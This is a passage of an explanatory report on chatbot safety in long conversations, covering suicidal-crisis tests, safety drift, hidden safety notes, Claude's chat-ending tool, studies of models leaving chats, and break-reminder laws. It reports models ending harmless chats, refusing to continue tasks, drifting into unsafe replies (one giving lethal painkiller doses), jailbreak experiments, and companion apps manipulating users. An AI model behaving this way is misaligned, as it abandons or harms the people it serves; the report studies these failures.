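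#### Suicidal crises in the public products

The largest test of finished products comes from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between May and July 2026, using the public interfaces of chatbots including the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. A model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or substituting the chatbot for professional care.

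| Product | Chats with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but an OpenAI model applied them, which could favour OpenAI's product. The ranking would be a weak basis for choosing between the two safest products.

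Both models look worse on a milder measure, the share of chats with at least one harmful behaviour, which was 48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5.5 this need not contradict OpenAI's 95%. If each reply had an independent 3.2% chance of a lapse, 48% of 20-turn chats would contain at least one. But the lapses were not independent. A 3.2% rate would produce about 0.6 lapses per chat, whereas Liao and colleagues counted an average of 2.1 harmful behaviours, with five or more in one chat in six. Some of the difference arises because one reply can contain several harmful behaviours. Most chats had few or no harmful behaviours, while a minority had many.

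GPT-5.5 also did better when the user was openly planning suicide than when the signs were vaguer. Five or more harmful behaviours appeared in 10.0% of its chats involving planning and 23.3% of those involving suicidal thoughts. Grok did worse with planning, at 100% compared with 65.0% for suicidal thoughts. The judge may read explicit conversations differently, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that it is weakest when warning signs are subtle, a problem OpenAI's May update was meant to address.

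#### Noticing a risk and acting on it

*SAFE-Teen* suggests that chatbots need to do more than notice warning signs. It ran 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, each up to 20 turns long, and scored them on 22 safety criteria. Without a system prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.4%. A prompt that told the model it was talking to a teenager cut the average failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

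Intermediate reasoning was available for some of the models. When that reasoning left out a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it included the risk but not all the necessary steps, 58% failed, and when it included a complete plan, 14% failed. Models may plan properly more often in easier cases, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a safety summary mainly helps a model notice a risk, so its value depends on training the model to act on it. None of the models in this analysis came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

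Changing the subject tests whether a chatbot still responds to a warning sign from a few turns earlier. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, scripted 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused help up to ten times, then asked to talk about something else and sent ten messages about medieval history. Nearly every chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. After the subject changed, the chatbot recommended help again in 53.6% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies to the history messages. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 0.7%, although it had kept recommending help longer than any other model before the change.

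In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help after fewer refusals. In both OpenAI lines, the number of refusals fell by about half. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that each release improves on the last, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Another hotline number may not help someone who has already refused nine. Yet the chatbots that stopped earliest also tended to present themselves as the user's support, while OpenAI says it trains its model to encourage connections with real people.

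#### Beyond 20 turns

Twenty turns is short for a test of safety drift. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three open-weight models, including one from OpenAI, through 51 replies to a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the last. The user was deliberately adversarial and the models were much smaller than those in the main chatbots, so the figures don't carry over directly to people in distress.

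Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on real chat logs. It discouraged harm in 63.2% of the replies that called for it, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots, but its rate fell by about 4 percentage points for every 100 additional messages of history. Retraining seems to have raised the initial rate considerably without stopping this decline. Setting the model to reason more did not measurably reduce its delusional replies.

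None of these tests involved separate conversations with one user over several days, so they can't be used to check the 39% and 52% figures that OpenAI reported for that case. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next.

ChatGPT can also alert parents when a teenager's chats show signs of acute distress, but this feature has done poorly in testing. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The alerts are separate from safety summaries, so a failure in the alerts doesn't prove a failure in the summaries.

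### Notes that the user cannot see

Tracking risk between conversations requires keeping sensitive records about users. Users can turn off ChatGPT's ordinary memory, but this does not disable safety features that use limited context in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, the same exception applies to temporary chats, which otherwise do not create or update memories. That page explains how to review, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, but lists no such controls for safety notes.

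People already have limited control over what ChatGPT records. Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes a Futurism report on a study of ChatGPT's ordinary memories. The study found that the chatbot had created 96% of them on its own and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Safety notes add a second record that is more sensitive and harder to inspect.

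OpenAI responds that the notes are factual, narrow in scope, short-lived and separate from personalisation. There is also a reasonable case against letting users delete them, since someone planning to hurt a former partner would have a strong reason to do so. That argument doesn't rule out letting users see or dispute the notes, although a person in crisis might confide less in a chatbot that showed them what it had recorded.

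It matters whether users can dispute notes, because notes can be wrong. Suppose the man in the invented case was drafting a crime novel on Monday, and the safety model's note didn't mention that he was writing about a character. On Thursday he wants to enrol in an evening class, and ChatGPT responds to an innocent question with concern about his anger. He can't correct the misunderstanding if he doesn't know about the note, and his protests may look like a reason for more caution. Such cases would barely affect the results of OpenAI's test of ordinary chats, because very few of the people in it would have a note, let alone a false one.

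OpenAI has a separate process for violence, with more protections. It says that trained staff review flagged accounts in context, that users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, and that it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It does not describe safety summaries as part of that process. If a chatbot only becomes more guarded, the user receives no decision to appeal.

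Users have no published way to correct a note, so the time limit is their main protection against a false one. The limit also makes the notes less useful when a delusion or grievance builds up over months, because a note about a warning sign in spring may have expired by autumn.

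## Letting the chatbot end the conversation

Safety summaries give the chatbot more information, but the user can keep writing indefinitely unless the model can end the chat. Microsoft's Bing Chat could end chats in 2023, and Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability in 2025. Anthropic added it mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests worth protecting, and that purpose determines which chats Claude ends.

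### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft's turn cap stopped every chat at the same length, however well it was going. Bing could also end a chat early because of its content. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two triggers for this, a classifier that closed the chat automatically and an instruction to the model. In one version of the instruction, Bing had to "stop responding and end the conversation" if it was in confrontation, stress or tension with the user. In another, which used the chatbot's code name, Sydney, it had to "disengage gracefully" when a user became adversarial.

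Users complained that Bing ended chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. A company with that aim has little reason to limit how often chats end, because a closed chat can't produce an embarrassing quotation. The instructions also relied on the model to judge whether there was a quarrel and who was causing it. Before Microsoft labelled the parts of the model's input, Bing sometimes confused the user's words with its own, so it could have ended a chat over hostility it had started.

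### How Claude closes a chat

Anthropic set narrower conditions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), posted on 15 August, the company had recently given the ability to those two models in its consumer chat apps, for "rare, extreme cases" of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. The models have a tool called end_conversation, a command that they can write into their output and that the software then carries out. With a user who is abusive or keeps demanding harmful material, the process goes like this:

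1. Claude refuses and tries several times to steer the conversation towards something productive.
2. If that fails and a productive exchange seems hopeless, Claude warns the user that it may end the chat.
3. If the user carries on, Claude calls the tool.
4. The software blocks new messages in that chat.

Users can also ask Claude to end the chat. Claude then checks that they understand this is permanent, and ends the chat once they confirm. Ensign and colleagues list the instructions that Opus 4 was receiving in July 2025, which include the warning and the confirmation.

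In the announcement, Anthropic says it directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The July instructions were broader and ruled out ending the chat in any case of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm, whether or not the risk was imminent. The broader rule is easier to apply because a chatbot often can't tell from a few lines of text how immediate the risk is.

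Closing a chat has little effect on the rest of the user's account. Their other chats stay open, and they can start a new one at once. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat, which creates a new branch from that point. If Claude closes a chat at turn 60 and the user rewrites their message at turn 58, the new branch contains the first 57 turns and can continue from there, while the original branch stays closed. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long-running conversations.

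### A precaution for the model

Anthropic says it developed the feature primarily as part of its exploratory work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests of their own. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, now or in the future. It argues that if there is some chance a model can suffer, and letting it leave an abusive conversation has almost no downside, the company should allow it. Anthropic adds that the feature also has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", but does not explain how.

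Because of this purpose, Claude may end a chat when users do things that might distress it, such as insulting it or repeatedly demanding harmful content. Neither the length of the chat nor a decline in Claude's own behaviour triggers the feature. The last-resort condition can't be met in a friendly chat where the model keeps agreeing with a user's delusion, because the user is polite and hasn't asked for anything forbidden, and the model isn't trying to redirect the conversation. Chat ending therefore doesn't cover many of the conversations that have worried people most.

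#### The evidence from Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's stated preferences and behaviour. It found what it calls "a robust and consistent aversion to harm", for example when users asked for sexual content involving minors or for information that would enable large-scale violence. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks, showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that let it. These behaviours arose mainly when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

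The announcement gives no figures for these findings. The first is also what one would expect from a model that Anthropic had trained to refuse such requests, whether or not it feels anything. "Apparent distress" describes the text a model writes, and a model trained on human writing can sound like a harassed person whether or not it feels distress. The findings are better evidence that Opus 4 would use the tool in these cases than that it would benefit from doing so.

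#### What later models said

In April 2026 Anthropic published a much longer welfare assessment in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the technical and safety report that accompanies a new model. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, about 50 times each. Mythos Preview expressed a preference for being able to leave conversations, arguing that consent matters and that a small subset of conversations is harmful. Its most common suggestion was a tool for ending conversations everywhere that Anthropic deploys it. Researchers also ran three longer interviews in which they gave the model internal documents about its development. In all three, it ranked the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, highly among its concerns.

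But the model also said that in most cases it would rather help abusive users than leave. Anthropic then asked five models to choose between various welfare measures and small acts of helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours of work. On average, they chose the ability to end interactions only 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any measure, compared with 88% for forming lasting relationships. The percentages depend heavily on wording, so the low ranking of chat ending is more informative than the 23%. Across all the measures, Mythos Preview chose welfare over minor helpfulness in 83% of cases when the question came from "the Anthropic model welfare team" and in 59% when it didn't mention the team.

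In 2025 Anthropic justified the feature by pointing to apparent distress. A later passage on Mythos, quoted by Sherwood News, instead describes the wish to end abusive chats as "a minimal form of control rather than as relief from distress".

Newer models also show less of the distress that Anthropic cited. In simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Opus 4 and 4.1 became more and more upset if a user kept criticising them, and sometimes mirrored a distressed user's feelings. Later models generally stayed calm. They may be better off, or Anthropic may only have trained them to write more calmly. Mythos Preview made a similar point in 83% of the interviews, saying its reports about itself might be unreliable because they came from its training.

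Weak evidence may be enough if the aim is a precaution that takes little effort. However, that reasoning includes only the effort of offering the tool, and leaves out the harm to users when Claude wrongly ends their chats.

### When models leave

Ensign and colleagues studied what a wider range of models do when they have a way out. Two of the three researchers had ties to Anthropic, one as an employee and one through its fellowship programme, but they used publicly accessible models and released their code and data. They call leaving a conversation "bailing" and offered it in three ways:

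| Method | How the model leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a command, as Claude does | The model can forget the option in a long chat |
| Phrase | It writes a fixed string of text | The model can forget the option in a long chat |
| Question | A temporary user message asks whether it wants to leave | Many false alarms, and the order of the options affects the answer |

The drawback of the first two methods is that a model could drift from its rule about ending the conversation, just as it drifts from its other rules. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is meant to counter the same weakness.

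The researchers then replayed real conversations from two collections of ChatGPT logs, WildChat and ShareGPT, using three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. At each user message, the model received the conversation so far and could reply or leave. The models left at some point in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

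They then found two reasons why these rates were too high. First, the earlier replies in the logs came from a different model, which could make a model up to four times as likely to leave. The researchers don't have a good explanation for this effect. GPT-4 answered most of the test prompts with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which may have contributed, but the effect was similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies were more varied. Second, about 22% of the departures under the question method were false alarms. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

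The fourfold effect could matter for safety routing, where a model also takes over a conversation that another model helped write. If large commercial models react the same way, a chat may be more likely to end just after a switch between models.

Counting whole conversations also hides the effect of length, because small errors add up over a chat, as they do with routing. A model that wrongly ended the chat in one reply out of 1,000 would close about 2% of harmless 20-turn chats but 18% of harmless 200-turn chats, if the errors were independent. Anthropic requires several attempts at redirection and a warning first, which should keep the rate far below that, but any remaining errors would still mostly affect people with the longest chats.

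#### Why they left

BailBench, a test set written to compare more models, has ten prompts for each of 163 kinds of situation. The median rate of leaving the conversation was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. Each test was a single message, with no abusive users and no role-play, so the results can't show how models respond to prolonged abuse.

Ensign and colleagues looked at all 8,319 real conversations from WildChat that one Qwen model had left under the question method. Many involved harmful requests or abusive users, as expected, but the model also left after users had correctly pointed out its mistakes, apparently because it had lost confidence in its accuracy. It sometimes left during role-play or when users pretended to be the assistant. The researchers suggest that models may leave role-play because people often use it to get around safeguards.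 The conversations also included 728 about fish dying from farts, probably all with the same user, so one persistent person can noticeably shift the rate at which a model leaves.

#### Leaving without refusing

Refusing a request and leaving the conversation were partly separate behaviours in two small Qwen models. The researchers added a successful jailbreak to the conversation, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The models then refused less often but left more often. They left without refusing in 0% to 2% of cases without a jailbreak, and in up to 34% with one.

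This is the best evidence that chat ending could help against safety drift. A model that has stopped refusing over a long conversation might still leave, which would give the company a second safeguard. The evidence is indirect, though. For the tool and the phrase, Ensign and colleagues estimated the rate by multiplying the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving, as if the two were independent. The jailbreaks were also sudden, whereas drift is gradual. Even the highest rate was only about a third of cases.

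### A test of Claude with an exit tool

In *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, Mehta (2026), an independent researcher, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the developer interface, using a simulated tool for ending the conversation and a short instruction paraphrased from Anthropic's announcement. Each script had five to eight user messages, and the simulated user continued whatever the model replied. Of the 208 conversations, 96 included the tool.

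| What the user did | Chats that Claude ended |
|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept making harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Sent pointless messages in a loop | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude and frustrated, but had a real task | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted Claude | 0 of 16 |
| Told Claude that it existed to serve them | 0 of 12 |
| Begged Claude not to leave, out of dependency | 0 of 12 |
| Was in a crisis | 0 of 8 |

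The model never ended a conversation over insults alone, although Anthropic lists abuse as a reason for the feature. In one case, a user kept insulting Claude while demanding a haiku about autumn, and Claude kept writing haikus. This fits Mythos Preview's stated preference for helping abusive users. It may also be the correct way to apply Anthropic's rule, since the user was still asking for something Claude could productively help with.

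Claude left none of the eight conversations with people in crisis, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If it wrongly left 31% of such chats, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of leaving none of eight (0.69^8). Claude did wrongly end two chats with frustrated users who were rude but still wanted help with a task.

In two of the 16 conversations with harmful requests, Claude gave the requested information and never used the tool. One user claimed to be a medical student and asked for lethal doses of common painkillers. Claude provided a table and repeated it three times later in the chat. Mehta concludes that the tool only enforces a judgement the model has already made, so it doesn't help when the model fails to recognise a request as harmful.

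This limits the hope that Ensign's team raised. Their jailbroken models may still have detected something wrong with the request, and leaving gave them a way to act on it. In the painkiller conversation, Claude treated the request as acceptable from the first reply, so nothing prompted it to leave. A long conversation can probably either weaken a model's tendency to refuse or change what it treats as normal. Chat ending could help only in the first case.

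The tool may also have made Claude slightly more appeasing in the chats it didn't leave. On a five-point scale of appeasement, its average score rose by 0.47 with insulting users and by 0.44 with users making harmful requests. The overall change was only 0.07, which could easily be chance, and a Claude model did the scoring. Mehta suggests that the phrase "last resort" in the instructions may have made the model reluctant to escalate.

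### Where the instructions went

Anthropic has changed what it publishes about the tool several times, and these changes don't reliably show which models have it:

| Date | Model | What the published text or the model says about ending chats |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Opus 4 | Last resort after many attempts; explicit warning; never in a crisis |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | May end the chat when mistreated, after a single warning |
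| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Nothing in the published prompt |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Nothing in the published prompt, but the model describes detailed rules |
| October and November 2026 | Opus 5 | Nothing in the published prompt |

Anthropic's published prompts included the idea that users should treat Claude decently before the rule about ending conversations. The Opus 4.5 prompt of November 2025 says Claude "can insist on kindness and dignity" when someone is insulting (Willison, 2025). Anthropic added the same line to the prompts for two other models.

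Under Anthropic's Fable 5 prompt of 9 June 2026, Claude stays polite if a person becomes "abusive or unkind" over the course of a conversation, and it can end the conversation when mistreated, after a single warning. Unkindness is a much lower bar than the "extreme cases" of August 2025, and the passage doesn't mention redirection or people in crisis. Anthropic may have included stricter rules in text it didn't publish, but someone who read only this passage would expect Claude to end conversations fairly easily.

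The passage doesn't appear in the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July or the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September. Anthropic instead tells Fable 5.1 that it needn't apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude, that it shouldn't become "increasingly submissive" towards abusive ones, and that it should "stay on the problem". The Opus 5 prompt has much the same wording, which was still there on 9 November. On its own, this wording encourages the model to stay and keep helping.

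Yet Fable 5.1 apparently still had the tool. When Willison asked about it, the model described two situations in which it would end a chat. If a user asks it to, it checks that they understand this is permanent and ends the chat only if they say yes. If abuse or harmful behaviour persists, it tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning that names the problem, and ends the chat only if the behaviour continues. According to the model, these rules are in the unpublished blocks that follow the core prompt.

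This account closely matches the July 2025 instructions, so the rules may have changed little in over a year. But Ensign's team published those instructions in August 2025 and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the model could have learned the rules from public sources, which weakens the evidence. That would not explain why it described them as part of its current instructions, unless it made that up.

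There is even less evidence about other models. In April 2026, Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list every tool it had (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). It listed 23 tools, but not end_conversation. Opus 4.7 may not have had the tool, or may have left it out. Claude can also find some tools by searching when it needs them, so the list may have omitted tools that weren't yet loaded.

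Keeping the rules unpublished is a bigger problem for this tool than for most others. If Claude closes someone's chat, they can't check whether it gave the required warning or should have tried harder to redirect them. Mehta mentions users who complained online that Claude had ended chats over what they considered ordinary disagreements. Without seeing the rules, neither they nor anyone else can tell whether Claude broke them.

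### Does closing a chat protect the user?

Ending a chat can reset the context, which helps when a model has been drifting, but only if the user starts again from nothing. Letting users edit and branch undoes most of that benefit. A user who branches near the end can continue with nearly all of the chat's history, and Shnaidman's experiments suggest that removing only a message or two would leave most of the drift intact.

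Anthropic could prevent this by allowing users to branch only from the first few turns, or by letting them copy out their work without reopening the chat. Users who had lost a long project, such as a 300-page novel in progress, would dislike both options. Branching is a smaller problem for protecting Claude's welfare, because Claude can end the conversation again if the user resumes the abuse.

#### Starting again

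Ending a chat is only a small inconvenience to people determined to get harmful material, who can open a new one within seconds and already know which requests didn't work. But a new chat removes the pressure built up over many turns, and that pressure can lead a model to give unsafe replies. In Salmani and Lewis's long adversarial conversations, much of the decline in safe replies had happened by the sixth reply. A model that ended the chat before then would have given far fewer unsafe replies.

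The last-resort rule makes chat ending less useful for preventing misuse, because it keeps Claude in the conversation through several rounds of refusing and redirecting, when a model may give in. Leaving earlier could help prevent misuse, but it could also close more chats wrongly. Anthropic chose to have Claude leave late, which makes sense for a feature it didn't design mainly for safety.

A company can also make it harder for a user to start a new chat. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude and has a companion version called Seren. Its model can block a user permanently or for as long as it chooses, though permanent blocks tend to happen only after abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service. Blocking a user has more effect than closing one chat, but a mistaken block also does far more harm, especially in an app that people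 may rely on when they are struggling.

#### People who need help

A frightened or desperate person may swear at a chatbot, reject every suggestion and demand something dangerous, and from the text alone they can look much like an abuser. If Claude ends the chat, that could confirm their belief that nobody will listen, and the chat may be the only place where they had described their situation.

Anthropic's exception is meant to prevent this, but it depends on Claude recognising the danger. Claude ends a chat only as a last resort, so the decision comes late in the conversation, when Kalinich and colleagues found detection to be weakest. In Mehta's crisis scripts, the user expressed distress openly and asked the model not to leave, which made the danger easier to recognise. A harder test would have the user mention a plan at turn 5, move on to ordinary topics and become abusive at turn 90.

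The warning provides some protection because it gives a person in trouble a chance to explain before Claude ends the chat. Claude could also include a crisis line's number in its final message with almost no downside, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in its announcement.

Keeping the chat open also carries a risk. If someone is planning to hurt another person, the exception keeps Claude in the conversation, where it might eventually drift into helping them. Anthropic accepts that risk, presumably because Claude can refuse to help without ending the chat and might persuade the person to stop.

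#### Harmless chats

Frustrated users are far more common than abusive ones. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic analysed conversations in its chat app and found that Claude expressed negative emotion in 1.7% of them. In 97% of those, Claude had failed at a task and the user had criticised it, while 8.6% involved strong abusive language, with some overlap. Per 100,000 conversations, that is about 1,650 with a failed task and an unhappy user, and about 146 with strong abuse. If Claude wrongly closed one in eleven of the chats with frustrated users, it would close about as many of them as there are abusive chats. In Mehta's small test, it closed one in six of the frustrated users' chats.

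These counts leave out abusive chats in which Claude's replies stayed neutral, so the real ratio is probably less lopsided. Anthropic's instructions are also longer than Mehta's paragraph and may prevent more errors. Even so, Claude has to be much better at recognising frustration than at recognising abuse, because frustration is so much more common. A user whose chat is ended by mistake can edit a message and continue, so the branching that weakens the reset also makes mistakes easy to fix.

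Users have also reported the model stopping work without a tool for ending the chat. Anthropic says several internal testers of Mythos Preview described it giving up on a task as too difficult and refusing to go on after several more messages. The company's monitoring hadn't picked this up. Removing the tool would therefore not guarantee that a model carries on, and with a visible ending the user at least knows what has happened.

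### Other chatbots

Few other companies appear to offer anything similar. In May 2026, Mehta wrote that OpenAI, Google and Meta had no publicly documented equivalent, so their chatbots could refuse requests but only the user could end the conversation. Microsoft was the first to let a chatbot end conversations, in a search product that it was trying to keep out of the news.

Some companion apps instead try to keep people talking. Mehta cites De Freitas and colleagues' audit of 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. The apps responded to 37% of them with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In the researchers' experiments, such messages increased use after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anthropic's 2026 prompts tell Claude to respect a user's wish to stop and not to ask them to stay. Willison first noticed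 this rule in the Opus 4.7 prompt in April. The rule may matter more for people in very long chats than Claude's ability to end a conversation, since it applies whenever someone wants to leave, even if the exchange has been friendly.

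## Break reminders and time limits for users

A rule that Claude must respect a goodbye leaves the user to decide when to go. Some companies and lawmakers want chatbots to remind users to take a break after one or three hours, or to lock them out for the day once they reach a limit. These measures target the user's behavior and don't change the model. A turn cap also stops the user, but its purpose is to shorten the text the model works from, which a break reminder doesn't do.

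### ChatGPT's pop-up

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, three weeks before it admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promises "gentle reminders during long sessions" and shows one. It is a small window with a message that the user has been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful".

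Neither button is labelled as a way to end the session, so users who want a break have to leave the app on their own. Dismissing the notice takes one click. OpenAI did not say how many minutes or messages trigger the reminder or how often it returns, only that it would keep adjusting the timing so that reminders feel "natural and helpful".

In the same post, OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Break reminders are compatible with that measure, since someone who logs off at midnight and returns at breakfast is still a daily user. Someone who returns every morning to the same troubled conversation also counts as a daily user.

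### Character.AI's notices and daily limit

Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, also began with reminders. In December 2024, after a second lawsuit over harm to teenagers, it said it would show all users a reminder after an hour of talking to a chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) adds that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the reminder.

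Ten months later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and, until then, limit them to two hours a day at first and then progressively less (Fortune, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, or about two million people. Character.AI also announced a system for checking ages, without which a limit for under-18s would apply only to those who gave their real date of birth.

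Character.AI's stated reasons included questions from regulators and the press about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that worry is right, no repair to the model would solve the problem, and limiting time is one of the few options left. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also raised safety drift, referring to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable, according to a Mashable article that CCStartup reposted.

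Character.AI does not appear to have published how the hourly notice or the daily limit affected use. Its decision to close the chats suggests it did not think notices were enough, although several lawsuits and regulatory attention might have led it to close them anyway.

Unlike a pop-up, a daily limit forces users to stop for the day. But it limits time, not conversation length, so it slows the build-up of text without preventing it. A teenager who sends one message a minute for two hours a day in the same chat will reach 600 turns by the end of the fifth day.

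Taking a chatbot away can also do harm. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a UC Berkeley bioethics professor warned that young users might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when the ban took effect, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The article also describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot and became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After his death, she understood his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common such reactions are, but it helps explain the shrinking limit, which a company spokesperson presented as part of a deliberately gradual phase-out.

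### What the law requires

New York and California now oblige companies to show periodic notices, and China has written rules for chatbots that behave like people. The three differ in whom they protect and in what the notice is for:

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who gets the notice | All users of AI companions | Users the company knows are minors | Users of humanlike AI services |
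| When | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | After two hours of continuous use, in the draft |
| What it must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Take a break |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | Injured people, through lawsuits | Government agencies |

#### New York

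New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) sets out the whole notice requirement in one sentence, under which the notice must state "verbally or in writing" that the user is not communicating with a human. The sentence does not mention breaks, but New York's governor presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use" in an announcement carried by Flack Broadcasting.

The law applies to products that form an ongoing emotional relationship with the user. According to Nelson Mullins, a law firm, it excludes systems that businesses use solely for customer service or staff productivity, and systems used mainly for research or technical assistance. It is less clear whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for both companionship and writing code.

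Section 1702 also doesn't specify how long a pause must be before a chat counts as a new interaction. The law might therefore require only one notice, at the start of the day, for someone who talks to a companion for ten hours in four sittings of two and a half hours.

An earlier, harsher version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, prescribed the exact words of the notice, in capitals of at least sixteen points, including a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". It also let injured people sue. The law doesn't include that wording or, for now, the right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* still describes a notice about being unable to feel emotions, so a company that followed it would show users a statement the law doesn't require.

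Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The maximum for a full year is about $5.5 million.

#### California

SB 243 explicitly requires break reminders only for minors. The text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires companies to provide the reminder "by default", which suggests that someone may be allowed to turn it off. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and advises companies to be cautious because people may bring civil claims. Claimants can seek $1,000 per violation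 or actual damages, whichever is higher.

The duty depends on what the company knows, so a company that checks users' ages takes on an obligation that a competitor can avoid by not checking. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have required notices every three hours for all users, and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging more use. The second requirement would have addressed the features that keep people using the product, whereas a notice leaves users to resist those features themselves.

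The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* covers chatbot bills in other US states.

#### China

In the last days of 2025, China's regulators published draft rules aimed at addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions and chatbots (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). According to Mayer Brown (2026), providers would have to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, keep exits easy to find, and let people leave without obstruction. They would also have to show pop-ups that identify the service as AI at first use, at each new login, and whenever they identified signs of excessive use.

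That last trigger depends on how a person is behaving as well as on time spent, and it requires the provider to decide what counts as excessive use.

Five agencies issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The two-hour interval comes from the draft and may have changed in the final version.

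### How far into a chat the notice arrives

Legislators set break reminders by the hour, while researchers measure conversations in turns. If a user sends one message a minute, Character.AI's hourly reminder arrives at turn 60, the prompt in China's draft rules at turn 120, and the notices in New York and California at turn 180. If the user sends one message every two minutes, each reminder arrives after half as many turns.

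Judging by these experiments, three hours is late for a first reminder. Moore and colleagues measured a decline in GPT-5.4's replies to suicidal users over roughly 175 extra turns, and by this estimate most of that decline would have happened before the New York notice first interrupted the chat. In Salmani and Lewis's adversarial conversations, much of the damage was done by the sixth reply. The three-hour interval predates these results, and a notice every six turns would be unbearable, but elapsed time is a poor guide to the state of a conversation.

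### Do people stop when a notice asks them to?
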